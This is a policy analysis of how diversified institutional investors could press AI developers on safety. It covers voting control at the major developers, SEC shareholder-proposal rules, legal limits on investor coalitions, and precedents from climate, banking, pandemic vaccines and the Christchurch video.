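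The universal-owner argument gives a different standard. If a safety report costs the developer $1 million and the disaster would cost listed companies the illustrative $26 trillion, the report is worth having if it lowers the probability of the disaster by at least one in 26 million. A diversified investor that voted against such a report would have to believe it would achieve almost nothing, or be ignoring its other holdings. Votes on the 2026 proposals can't show whether investors apply this standard, because a report on water use or training data could do nothing to prevent a disaster, and an investor could reasonably oppose it.

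A fairer test would be a proposal asking Alphabet or Meta to let outside evaluators check their most capable models for dangerous abilities before release, and to publish a summary of the results. The Norwegian fund already expects independent verification of AI systems, so voting against the proposal would be hard to reconcile with its own guidance. BlackRock and Vanguard would have to decide whether the risk was material to the developer. If they opposed a proposal that the Norwegian fund supported, poor drafting would probably not be the reason.

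## How much power they have over the companies building advanced AI

If the large managers overcame their reluctance and voted in the interest of their clients' whole portfolios, they could win a contested vote at Microsoft or Amazon with enough support from other shareholders. At most other developers of advanced AI, the founders or a non-profit body would still make the final decision.

### Who holds the deciding votes

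| Developer | Where index funds could find it in December 2026 | Who decides a shareholder vote |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | S&P 500 and global indices | Ordinary shareholders |
| Amazon | S&P 500 and global indices | Ordinary shareholders, though the founder has just under a tenth of the votes |
| Alphabet | S&P 500 and global indices | Two founders, with 52.7% |
| Meta | S&P 500 and global indices | One founder, with 60.8% |
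| SpaceX (Grok) | Nasdaq-100 | Its founder, Elon Musk |
| Anthropic | MSCI's global indices, and the Nasdaq-100 from 21 December | Seven founders, with at least 50.1% |
| OpenAI | Unlisted | A non-profit foundation appoints the board |
| Alibaba | Emerging-market indices | Shareholders, but a partnership of insiders nominates most directors |
| DeepSeek | Unlisted | Its founder |

Microsoft and Amazon give each share one vote. The Big Three cast about a quarter of the votes at a typical S&P 500 company, so they would need another quarter from other investors to unseat a director. Microsoft and Amazon also own large stakes in other AI developers, but winning a vote at Microsoft would not give a fund any say over OpenAI.

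Alphabet has dual-class shares, which give its founders far more voting power than their economic stake. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) lists three classes: Class A shares with one vote each, Class B shares with ten, and Class C shares, which make up 45% of the total, with none. Insiders hold nearly all of the Class B shares, which are 6.9% of all shares and carry 58.9% of the votes. In April, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had 52.7% of the votes, slightly below the 52.9% used for the earlier table of AI proposals. BlackRock, the largest disclosed outside holder, had 2.5%.

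Mark Zuckerberg holds 60.8% of the votes at Meta, so he can defeat a shareholder proposal on his own. If every other shareholder voted for it, it would receive 39.2%. In late October 2026, a lawsuit in Delaware's Court of Chancery challenged a change to Meta's share structure meant to preserve his control, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

While SpaceX was private, Musk held about 42% of its equity and 79% of its votes. If he kept his high-vote shares, the company could have ended his majority only by issuing new shares with more than half as many votes as all existing shares combined.

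Anthropic has the most elaborate share structure, with five classes described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to go public. The public buys Class A, which has one vote per share. A company owned by the seven founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds Class T, which elects a majority of the directors. Employees receive Class E, which votes only on certain limited matters. Class N has no votes and belongs mainly to business partners, so owning shares in Alphabet or Amazon would probably give a fund little indirect voting power over Anthropic.

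The founders also own ordinary shares, which gave each of them 1.6% of the total vote after the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven vote together, they have about 61%, almost the same as Zuckerberg, though their shares are worth less than a tenth of the company. Public shareholders therefore cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes. Four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes, and if the founders deadlock, it votes in proportion to everyone else's shares.

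The trust can replace most of the board, but the founders and employees together may be able to overrule it, as Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so only about a third will face election each year (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). Outside shareholders will then have more votes than they do now, but will need several years to replace the whole board.

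OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave its non-profit foundation about 26% of the company and the power to appoint and remove directors. Microsoft received about 27%. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI filed a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026. Investors will not learn what voting rights public shareholders would get until OpenAI publishes a version of the prospectus. Anthropic's first draft had no founders' share, but a later amendment added one.

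Outside shareholders' power over Chinese developers varies. DeepSeek has no outside shareholders with any control. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Alibaba has been public for years, but a partnership made up mostly of its senior managers can nominate a simple majority of the board. If shareholders reject a nominee, the partnership can appoint an interim replacement, so foreign funds may never get to choose most of the directors.

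### The 2026 vote on equal voting rights at Alphabet

In June 2026, two religious and socially minded investors asked Alphabet to move to one vote per share within seven years. The proposal won 31.1% support, the highest of the ten shareholder proposals on the ballot. Alphabet does not publish results by share class, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that support among outside shareholders was 95.9%, by assuming that all Class B shares voted with the board and excluding them.

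The assumption probably slightly overstates Class A shareholders' support for the proposal. Directors and executives hold 92.2% of Class B, and some of the other Class B holders may have voted in favour. If all of them did, Class A support would be about 80%, still a large majority.

By the same method, support for executive pay falls from 80.8% to an estimated 40.7% without Class B shares. John Hennessy, who chairs the committee responsible for governance, officially won 85% of the vote, and an estimated 53.8% without Class B. He would have kept his seat even if he had won less than half of the outside shareholders' votes. Support for the proposal on data used to train AI rises from 12.2% to 37.6%, well above the minimum of 26% in the earlier table.

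Founders' votes also make it harder to bring a proposal back. Under federal rules, a company may leave a proposal off the ballot if it won less than 5% the last time shareholders voted on it. At Alphabet, a proposal needs about 15% of the outside vote to reach 5% in the official count. The request to put AI oversight in the audit committee's charter won an estimated 11.5% of the outside vote and 3.7% in the official count, so Alphabet could leave it off next year's ballot.

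Alphabet had partly met the audit committee proposal's demands before the vote by creating a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. It cited the new committee when opposing the proposal, though the committee met only once in 2025.

### Why founders do not share the diversified owner's motive

Founder control would be less of a problem if founders were universal owners themselves. A founder who had sold most of their shares and bought an index fund would lose money when their company damaged others, and could change its behaviour without persuading anyone.

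Dharmapala and Khanna (2023), in *Controlling Externalities*, point out that dual-class shares let a founder sell shares without losing control. To check whether founders do so, they measured how much of each controlling shareholder's wealth was in their own company at 24 large technology companies around the world. The average was 65%, and at Amazon and Facebook it was over 90%. Companies with dual-class shares or similar structures averaged 65%, against 66% for the others, so founders had made little use of this option.

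Suppose, in the illustrative example, that a founder has $200 billion, with 65% in the $3 trillion developer and the rest spread over the market. The $5 billion safety measure would cost them about $217 million through their stake. It would lower the probability of losing a fifth of their wealth by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $40 million, so they have a financial incentive to oppose it. If all $200 billion were spread over the market, the measure would cost them about $8 million for the same benefit, and they would have an incentive to support it.

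| Share of the founder's wealth in the developer | Highest safety cost the founder would accept |
|---|---|
| 100% | $0.6 billion |
| 65% | $0.9 billion |
| 12% | $5 billion |
| 2.3% (fully diversified) | $26 billion |

A founder who sells a third of their shares therefore has almost the same financial interest as before. They would have to sell most of their shares before that interest resembled an index fund's.

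Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that founders may keep their shares because they are too optimistic about their companies, and because selling would trigger tax on decades of gains. Outside shareholders may also want a founder to keep a large stake, because a founder with little money in the company has less reason to work hard and more reason to enrich themselves at its expense. The study covers only very large companies, and its data predate the current AI boom. It also measures only financial incentives, and a founder who fears that AI could kill them and their children has a strong reason for caution regardless of what they own.

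Anthropic could be an exception. Its founders can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the listing before they lose their say over the Class F share, and they have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% (Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026)). They could come close to being the diversified controllers that Dharmapala and Khanna describe. They have not done so yet, since each sold only about 3.4 million shares in the offering, or 1.4% of their holding.

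Pressure from index funds could also push risky work into private companies. Dharmapala and Khanna imagine a company that is worth $110 if it pollutes and $100 if it doesn't, while the pollution costs other listed companies $12. Diversified shareholders would want it to stop polluting. A private equity fund that owned nothing else could buy the company, resume polluting and earn the extra profit. A private buyer could hardly afford Alphabet, but smaller developers can choose whether to go public.

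### The rule that puts proposals on the ballot

Most AI proposals in recent years reached shareholders because of Rule 14a-8, which dates from 1942. The rule requires a listed US company to include a shareholder's proposal in the material it sends to all voters, unless one of 13 exceptions applies. Without the rule, an investor might have to contact the other shareholders at its own expense.

For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, whether they agreed that it could. In November 2025 the SEC stopped judging these requests. A company now only has to state that it has grounds for exclusion, and the staff reply that they have no objection. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) compares this to a rubber stamp.

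The law firm saw no sign that companies abused their new freedom in 2026, but investors filed 19% fewer proposals, 627 in total. Social proposals fell by about a third, while governance proposals rose by 21%. Investors may have chosen subjects that companies would find harder to exclude. Six investors went to court over exclusions. Three cases settled, the investor won one, and the companies largely won two. The SEC will follow the same procedure in 2027.

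On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) argues that the agency never had the authority to make the rule, and that state law and companies' own documents should decide what shareholders may propose. Under a second change, a company could more often use votes that shareholders had entrusted to it to defeat proposals that other investors raise at a meeting without its help. Shareholders could opt out of having their votes used this way.

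Public comments closed on 20 November. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, in *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), considers approval likely because all the current commissioners are Republican appointees, though lawsuits could follow. A&O Shearman does not expect a final decision in time to affect the 2027 meetings. Campaigners are asking Congress to stop the SEC, and McRitchie (2026) published talking points for them in *Lobby Day* on 1 December.

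State law could be much less generous to shareholders. A 2025 statute in Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets some listed companies refuse a shareholder's proposal unless the shareholder holds at least $1 million of the company's stock or 3% of the votes. BlackRock would easily qualify but rarely files proposals. The investors who do file them are often small and would be the first to lose access to the ballot.

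SEC staff have also approved programmes that let individual investors give a standing instruction to vote their shares as management recommends (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026)). If many of the small shareholders who now don't vote joined these programmes, management would gain votes at Microsoft and Amazon, the two US developers where outside shareholders can still win a vote.

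### Limits on pressing a company

American law treats investors that try to influence control of a company differently from those that only hold its shares. Anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares must report the stake. A passive holder can file a short form, Schedule 13G. Other holders must file Schedule 13D, which sets out their plans, and update it within two business days of any important change. That would be a heavy burden for index funds, which trade constantly.

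In February 2025, SEC staff narrowed what investors may do and still count as passive. An investor can explain its views and how they affect its votes and still use the short disclosure form, but it may lose that right if it says or implies that it will oppose directors unless the company does as it asks. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they worked out what they could still say.

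The rule can restrict a fund even where its votes can't change the outcome. BlackRock has only 2.5% of Alphabet's total votes, but it holds about 6% of the Class A shares, which is above the 5% threshold. If it told Alphabet's directors to accept outside testing or lose its support, it might have to file the longer form, even though the founders can ignore the threat.

Antitrust law is a second limit. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the firms had used their stakes in competing coal producers to cut output and raise prices. In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead. He had to assume that the allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that the firms broke the law.

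The same theory could apply to a manager that asked several AI developers to slow their releases together. Asking one developer to protect its models from theft carries far less legal risk, because no developer produces less as a result.

A third question is whether shareholders can sue directors for ignoring the shareholders' other investments. James McRitchie, an individual investor and the campaigner quoted above, sued Zuckerberg and Meta's other directors and officers on these grounds in 2022. In his complaint, which Dharmapala and Khanna quote at length, he argued that most of Meta's shareholders are diversified, and that the company harmed their portfolios by damaging public health and the rule of law. He added that Zuckerberg gained from this because his wealth was concentrated in Meta.

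In 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company and need not maximise the value of their other investments. A universal owner therefore cannot sue in Delaware to make a developer weigh the $26 trillion at stake in the illustrative disaster, and can only try to elect directors who will find a reason to be careful.

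Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations, and Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Their boards can openly consider the harm that a model might do to airlines, hospitals or strangers, which is what a universal owner would like Meta's board to do. But public shareholders in these companies have either votes that count for little or no votes at all.

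### Why an index fund cannot threaten to sell

An ordinary investor who dislikes a company's conduct can threaten to sell. Dharmapala and Khanna find this threat hard to believe from an index fund, because the fund is supposed to hold a representative sample of the market. Alphabet's executives know that if the fund sold their shares and the price rose, its return would fall behind the index and its clients would notice.

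Index funds have little choice about which new listings they buy. Nasdaq lets very large new companies into the Nasdaq-100 under a fast-entry rule, which it used for SpaceX and then for Anthropic (MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026)). Funds that follow the index must buy the shares, whatever rights they carry, so a founder planning a listing can count on buyers who will not bargain over votes.

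Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds can sell shares in AI companies or refuse to buy them. A sale has little effect if other investors will buy the shares at nearly the same price.

### The levers that remain

Votes against directors do not depend on Rule 14a-8, so investors could still cast them if the rule were abolished. They could work at Microsoft and Amazon, where a board whose safety chair narrowly kept their seat would probably take the matter seriously, even if the vote did not force it to act. At Alphabet and Meta, such votes can embarrass directors but not remove them. Hennessy, for example, remains in place despite his estimated 53.8%.

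Investors have more power over a company when it needs to raise money by issuing shares. Alphabet doesn't need to, since its operations produced $164.7 billion of cash in 2025 against $91.4 billion of capital spending, and it spent $45.7 billion buying back its own shares. Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion from the public and $26 billion in a private sale of shares (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026)). Buyers who objected to the founders' 50.1% could have stayed away, but demand was strong enough that Anthropic priced the shares above its initial range. Now that it has the money, Anthropic has little reason to reconsider that arrangement.

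The private sale went to technology and chip companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Broadcom, most of which sell Anthropic computing power or chips. These investors are unlikely to demand restraint, because a supplier earns more when its customer trains larger models.

Lenders might seem better placed than shareholders, because a lender receives only interest and its money back however well the company does. It therefore bears part of the loss from a disaster without sharing the gains from taking risks. Loan agreements often contain conditions, called covenants, which could require outside evaluation of new models. The large managers run both bond funds and share funds, so they could use their influence as lenders as well as shareholders.

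Charging higher interest may not put much pressure on a developer, though. Suppose lenders charged an extra half a percentage point on $100 billion of a developer's debt until it adopted the illustrative $5 billion measure. The penalty would be $500 million a year, so it would take ten years to add up to the cost of the measure, and longer with discounting. Another lender could also offer the usual rate without the condition. Lenders have even less influence through loans for data centres, because the borrower is often a company that owns the building and has no say over which models its tenant releases.

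Suppliers also lend to developers. After the share sale, Google was still offering Anthropic another $10 billion under their financing agreement, and Broadcom has offered to finance part of what Anthropic pays for its equipment, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). A developer with these offers and well over $200 billion in cash does not have to accept a pension fund's conditions.

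Investors can bargain more in private funding rounds, because they negotiate contracts directly with the company. They can ask for information, a seat on the board or a veto over certain decisions. Some universal owners take part, including Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, which both invested in Anthropic's September 2025 round. Their best chance to ask for safety terms came before the listing, when the company was still designing its share classes.

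OpenAI is the remaining opportunity for investors to gain influence, and its position has weakened. It recently cut the size and target valuation of its latest funding round, which valued it at $1.25 trillion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that revenue barely grew in October and November, and that investors have become more worried about the company's finances. OpenAI has promised to buy about $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade and had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. It will need more money, so a group of sovereign wealth funds could plausibly ask for independent testing as a condition of investing. But investors worried about revenue may prefer to ask for faster growth.

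Lobbying for regulation avoids the problem of founder control, because a law binds Meta, which Zuckerberg controls, as much as it binds Microsoft. Regulation also covers unlisted developers and reduces the danger that customers and risk move to a competitor. Dharmapala and Khanna conclude that the weak incentives of controlling shareholders make government regulation more important.

Lobbying for a law also looks worthwhile on the illustrative figures. Suppose a law made five developers each adopt a $5 billion security measure that did not delay their releases, and each measure lowered the probability of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Listed companies would gain about $130 billion at a cost of $25 billion. The ten pension funds from the earlier example, which together own 5% of every company, would gain about $5 billion after costs. They could justify spending $30 million on the campaign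 if it raised the chance of the law passing by about 0.6 percentage points. Although a US law would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba when they train models in China, and politicians may resent fund managers who lobby, investors can lobby without needing shareholder votes at any company.

### Which lever would reach a model's release

Executives decide when to train or release a model, sometimes with a committee of the board. By the time shareholders vote at an annual meeting on whether a developer should describe its safety tests, the model they are worried about may already have millions of users and a successor in training. Votes against directors come just as late, but they can change who sits on the committee.

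The trust chooses most of Anthropic's board, which has a safety and risk committee. At OpenAI, the non-profit's safety committee can halt a release, under commitments the company made to Delaware's attorney general when it restructured. These bodies have the power a universal owner would want, but they do not answer to shareholders. Investors can write to them or meet them, and may find them sympathetic.

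Investors could influence the decision directly through a funding contract, for example one that released money only after outside evaluators had examined the developer's newest model. This would work best with a developer that was short of cash, and OpenAI is the closest to that of the developers in the table. The contract would have to be signed before the company lists its shares, and the investors would have to put safety ahead of getting into the funding round.

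A law requiring independent testing before release would apply to every developer in the country that passed it, including those where outside shareholders have no votes. Supporting such a law is therefore the most promising option for an investor worried about the whole market, though it depends least on owning shares. At Microsoft and Amazon, investors could also ask directors to support the law and vote against directors who lobbied to weaken it.

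## What diversified owners did about climate, banking and pandemic risk

Investors have had only a few years to respond to AI, but they have long owned companies whose conduct damages the rest of their holdings. If universal owners act to protect their whole portfolios, we would expect them to have pressed oil companies to emit less, banks to take fewer risks and drug companies to share what they knew about COVID-19, even when this cost those companies money.

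### Emissions at companies the Big Three own

Condon's estimate for Exxon and Chevron suggests that large diversified managers gain from lower emissions. In *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World*, Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues (2020) tested whether companies emit less when the Big Three own more of them, using about 42,000 annual observations of companies in 24 countries from 2005 to 2018. The *Journal of Financial Economics* published the study as Azar, Duro and colleagues (2021).

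One study used the asset managers' own lists of calls and meetings with companies. BlackRock reported talking to 1,458 companies in a year, State Street to 686, and Vanguard to 356 in six months. High emitters were more likely to appear on the lists. In the same test on meetings about other subjects, emissions made no difference, which suggests that the managers did single out polluters to discuss the environment.

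Emissions then fell more at large companies where the Big Three held more shares. Among members of the MSCI World index, a combined stake about two percentage points larger was associated with emissions about 2% lower. The Big Three held 4.8% of the average company in this group. If their stakes caused the whole difference, a 4.8% stake would have lowered emissions by roughly 5%, or by about 15% on the highest estimate for this group. Ormazabal and colleagues cite a UN-commissioned finding that world emissions must fall by about 5% every year until 2030 to limit warming to 1.5 degrees.

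The pattern appeared only where the combined stake passed 3% to 4%, roughly the level at which the managers' votes might start to decide a contested election. It was absent among smaller companies and strongest in the last years of the sample, when the managers were making more public commitments on climate. Vanguard, which made the fewest commitments, contributed least to the pattern.

To check whether the Big Three just own more of the companies that were going to cut emissions anyway, the study used the Russell indices, which rank American companies by size every year. The largest 1,000 go into one index and the next 2,000 into another. A company ranked just below the cutoff is one of the biggest in its index, so index funds buy more of it than of an almost identical company just above the cutoff. Landing below the cutoff raised the Big Three's stake by nearly one percentage point. Each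 extra point was associated with 5% to 7% lower emissions.

Even so, Ormazabal and colleagues write that their evidence does not show that the Big Three caused the emissions cuts. They also did not test whether the cuts made shareholders richer, so the study cannot show that any fund manager asked a company to lose money for the sake of the manager's other holdings. The managers may have wanted to please clients who care about the climate.

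*Doing Good by Doing Nothing* (Goyal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that requires no investor pressure. It covers 988 companies in 30 countries that joined one of 55 newly created indices between 2010 and 2018. Index providers usually name the members within days of announcing a new index, so companies have little chance to prepare. Within three years, the newly included companies emitted 12.9 fewer tonnes of greenhouse gas per million dollars of revenue than similar companies outside the indices, and the most carbon-intensive ones emitted 79.4 fewer.

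Funds that track an index do not sell when a company reports a bad quarter. After companies joined an index, their share prices fell about 30% less when earnings disappointed. The companies then spent more on equipment and green projects, and their profitability declined. Goyal and colleagues found no change in shareholder proposals, voting or the Big Three's ownership. They note that other studies based on the Russell indices found limited or even negative effects on environmental ratings. Index funds' share of the companies rose by only about a third of a percentage point, a small change to cause such large effects, so other researchers should try to reproduce the result.

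If this explanation is right, index ownership could help an AI developer pay for safety, because the developer's managers would worry less about quarterly earnings. But the mechanism doesn't favour caution, since the same patience would also make it easier to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which could speed up AI development.

The Big Three later retreated from climate campaigns, which allows a further test. If their pressure lowered emissions, the link between their stakes and companies' emissions should have weakened after about 2022. If the link did not weaken, the explanation based on patient shareholders would be more plausible.

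### The growth and retreat of Climate Action 100+

Climate Action 100+ is a coalition of investors that presses the largest emitters to cut emissions, disclose climate risks and make their boards responsible for those risks. It began in 2017 and, according to Condon, had 360 members with $34 trillion in assets by the 2019 annual meeting season. BlackRock and State Street joined in 2020.

Investors' best-known success on climate came at Exxon in 2021, when a small hedge fund, Engine No. 1, won three board seats with the votes of BlackRock and other large managers. The fund campaigned on Exxon's poor financial performance at a time when the pandemic had sharply reduced oil profits, according to Mother Jones' *Trump's SEC is threatening big investors that pushed ExxonMobil on climate risk* (2026). It did not ask Exxon to lose money to benefit the other companies Exxon's shareholders owned. If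 the universal-owner theory is right, the managers would also have supported such a challenge in a good year for oil.

Climate Action 100+ (2024) reports that 77% of the companies it targets have promised net zero emissions by 2050 and 93% have given a board committee oversight of climate risk. Governments were also asking for these changes, so the figures do not show how many companies would have made them without the coalition.

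In June 2023 the investor coalition Climate Action 100+ moved from asking companies to disclose their climate risks to asking them to carry out plans to reduce those risks. Eight months later, the investment arms of JPMorgan and State Street left, and BlackRock transferred its membership to its international business. These moves removed nearly $14 trillion of assets from the coalition, according to The Japan Times (2024). The bond manager PIMCO also left. Vanguard and Fidelity had never joined, ESG Dive reported.

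BlackRock said coalition members now had to commit to using clients' assets to pursue emissions cuts, which would raise legal problems, particularly in the United States. This comes close to refusing to act as a universal owner on its clients' behalf. Politics may also have played a part. A Republican-led House committee had subpoenaed BlackRock and State Street over the coalition two months earlier, according to S&P Global.

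The pension funds mostly stayed in Climate Action 100+, which still had nearly 700 members later in 2024, including the California teachers' fund (Chief Investment Officer, *Institutional Investors Reaffirm Support for Climate Action 100+ Following Departures*). Brad Lander, who helped oversee New York City's pension funds as its comptroller, accused the departing managers of giving in to politicians and risking trillions of dollars of their clients' money (NYC Comptroller, 2024).

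The split between owners and managers fits the sceptics' argument that managers have weaker reasons to act than the people whose money they invest, but fees alone cannot explain who left. A similar group, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, suspended its work in January 2025 after BlackRock left and resumed about a year later with more than 250 members, down from roughly 330. None of the nine largest managers joined the relaunch, according to *NZAM Revived* (Grogan-Fenn 2026), although Amundi, Allianz Global Investors and State Street's European and British subsidiaries did. Those firms also depend on fees, so political pressure in the United States probably mattered more.

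In February 2026 Vanguard agreed to pay nearly $30 million to settle its part of the antitrust case over coal. The settlement also bars Vanguard and its American subsidiaries from initiatives that advocate emissions targets.

In October the SEC published a report on the Exxon vote, having decided against enforcement but expressing "serious concerns", according to Legal 500's *SEC Issues Section 21(a) Report On Investor Coalitions* (2026). Climate Action 100+ had flagged shareholder votes that matched its goals. The SEC also alleges that people linked to the coalition used bad publicity, phone calls and meetings to influence members' votes, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Investigative Report Addresses Possible Schedule 13D Reporting Obligations* (2026). In the SEC's view, such conduct may make the members a single "group" under securities law, even if they deny being one. They might then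 have to file the longer disclosure form described in the previous section.

The SEC applies this reasoning to any similar organisation, so a coalition on AI safety would face it from the start. A group that shares research and lets each member decide how to vote would run less risk than one that flags votes and embarrasses members who dissent, but it would also have less influence over a manager that would rather do nothing.

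### Votes on environmental proposals

In 2017, 18 proposals asked fossil fuel companies and utilities to analyse how they would fare if the world limited warming to two degrees. They averaged 41% support and three won a majority, according to Condon. In the year to June 2026, shareholders voted on 45 environmental proposals of all kinds. These averaged 11.2% support and none passed, according to *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* by McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues. The 45 include proposals from critics of climate policy, which get few votes. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* excludes these and puts average support at 16%.

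The 2017 proposals were a popular type, so the two years are not directly comparable. Still, support from individual managers has fallen steeply. BlackRock supported over 40% of environmental and social proposals in 2021 and one of 318 in 2026. Sponsors have responded by submitting fewer proposals. Companies received 182 environmental proposals in 2024 and 97 in 2026, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026).

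BlackRock's complaints about the quality of the proposals may explain some of the fall. But a universal owner's financial interest in a stable climate cannot have dropped by nine-tenths in five years. The fall is easier to explain by the lawsuits and political trouble that managers now face for opposing companies. On this evidence, the portfolio motive was either absent or too weak to outweigh a moderate increase in legal and political pressure.

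One lesson for AI is that asset managers might support safety proposals while it is safe and popular to do so, and stop when the politics change. While support is high, investors who want lasting results should ask for changes that companies cannot easily reverse, such as new directors or published testing contracts.

### Banks before 2008

An index fund that owned banks in 2007 also owned most of the large companies that borrowed from them, so, by Gordon's reasoning, the fund's manager should have tried to restrain the banks.

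A British shareholder vote counts against the theory that diversified owners will try to prevent market-wide risks. In August 2007, when credit markets were already in trouble, Royal Bank of Scotland asked its shareholders to approve its part in a takeover of the Dutch bank ABN Amro. Many of the large shareholders were pension funds and insurers that also owned much of the rest of the British market, yet about 95% of the votes were in favour. Little more than a year later, the British government began a rescue of the bank that eventually cost about £45 billion.

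One vote at one bank is weak evidence, but the official review after the crisis criticised institutional investors more generally. Perhaps they saw the danger and each left the others to act, or perhaps they failed to see it, since bank profits were high and a bank that takes more risk looks well run until the loans fail. The case is weaker evidence about today's Big Three, which were much smaller then. BlackRock became a giant of index investing only in December 2009, when it bought Barclays Global Investors.

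AI resembles banking more than climate change in this respect. A developer that shortens its safety tests will release products sooner and report higher sales, and shareholders will see the sales before they see any accident. An investor who judges developers by their results would therefore approve of the riskier one, as RBS shareholders did. After 2008, the pressure on banks to hold more capital came mainly from regulators, whose rules applied to every large bank at once.

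### Drug companies in 2020

The pandemic gave universal owners an unusually strong reason to intervene. World shares had lost $18 trillion in about a month, so getting a vaccine a few weeks earlier would have been worth far more to a diversified fund than any drug company's profit on it. In the spring of 2020, large investors appealed to drug companies to cooperate with one another on vaccines and treatments. Of the three campaigns described here, on climate, the pandemic and social media, this one came closest to asking an industry to put the whole economy ahead of competition among its companies.

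Drug companies did cooperate on Covid-19 vaccines, but it is hard to establish what part investors played. Pfizer and BioNTech had announced their partnership in March 2020. Governments ordered hundreds of millions of doses before the trials ended, which removed much of the risk of working fast. AstraZeneca promised to sell its vaccine without profit during the pandemic, and its partner, Oxford University, had its own reasons to want that.

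Cooperation stopped where it would have cost companies the most. The World Health Organization set up a pool in May 2020 for sharing patents and manufacturing knowledge, but Pfizer and Moderna, whose vaccines brought in more than $50 billion in 2021, did not join. A universal owner had some reason to ask for more sharing, because a longer pandemic disrupted its other companies' supplies and sales, but it also had a reason to leave the profits alone, since they encourage companies to develop the next vaccine. The case for asking was weaker still because the people who waited longest for doses lived mostly in countries with little weight in an index fund.

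Investors in AI developers could make a similar appeal, for example by asking them to share what they learn about dangerous behaviour in their models. This would be a small burden on each developer and would probably raise fewer antitrust objections than asking them to slow down together.

### Social media after the Christchurch attack

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Copies spread to Twitter and to YouTube, which Alphabet owns. New Zealand's public investment funds, led by its sovereign wealth fund, the NZ Super Fund, asked the three companies to strengthen their controls on such material. About 100 investors from around the world joined them.

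Universal-owner theory does not predict this campaign, because the attack did almost no damage to other listed companies and the funds had only tiny stakes in the three they approached. The funds acted for a grieving and angry public, which is closer to Hart and Zingales' idea that shareholders care about more than wealth. Investors may therefore respond to an AI accident that kills people even if share prices barely move.

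Facebook said in May 2019 that it would suspend users from live video after a single serious breach of its rules. It later rewrote the charter of its board's audit and risk committee to cover content that breaks those rules. Facebook, Google and Twitter signed the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments organised by the governments of New Zealand and France. An industry body through which the companies share digital fingerprints of terrorist videos became an independent organisation.

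Governments probably deserve most of the credit. Within three weeks of the attack, Australia made it a crime to be slow in removing such videos, and the Christchurch Call brought together heads of government and technology executives. The change to Facebook's committee charter looks more like the investors' work, since politicians seldom ask for charter changes. Mark Zuckerberg controlled Facebook's votes and could have refused, but agreeing meant giving up almost nothing.

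### How AI compares

| Harm | Visible before the worst came? | How soon it came | Were governments pushing the same way? | Cost of the request to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Yes, through measurements and forecasts | Over decades | At first, but the US later reversed | Low for disclosure, high for producing less |
| Banking crisis | Hardly | Within a year or two | No | High, since safer lending earned less |
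| Pandemic | Yes | Already under way | Yes, and they paid | Low for joint research, high for sharing technology |
| Christchurch video | Yes | Had already happened | Yes | Low |
| AI disaster | Only as small incidents | Unknown, perhaps within years | In the European Union, less clearly elsewhere | Low for reports, high for long delays |

Investors got the quickest response when the public had already seen people die, governments were also pressing companies, and the request would cost them little. AI has so far produced incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed specialists but killed nobody. A worse accident would make an investor campaign easier, but after the largest disasters, a campaign might come too late.

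Regulation seems to support investor pressure as well as substitute for it. Large managers were more willing to press oil companies when climate rules were tightening, because they could argue that they were only asking a company to prepare for the law. That argument has weakened in the United States, where the SEC said in May 2026 that it intended to rescind its climate disclosure rule, according to ICCR's *Exxon Declares War On Its Dissenters*. In Europe, investors can already point to the AI Act when they ask a developer how it controls risk.

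None of the four cases clearly shows diversified owners making a company accept a large cost, before any visible disaster, to protect their other holdings. The emissions study comes closest, but its evidence on cause is disputed. A $5 billion safety measure like the one in the earlier examples would therefore be a harder request than any these investors are known to have won. Outside testing that cost a developer little and caused no delay would be much more like the changes Facebook accepted.

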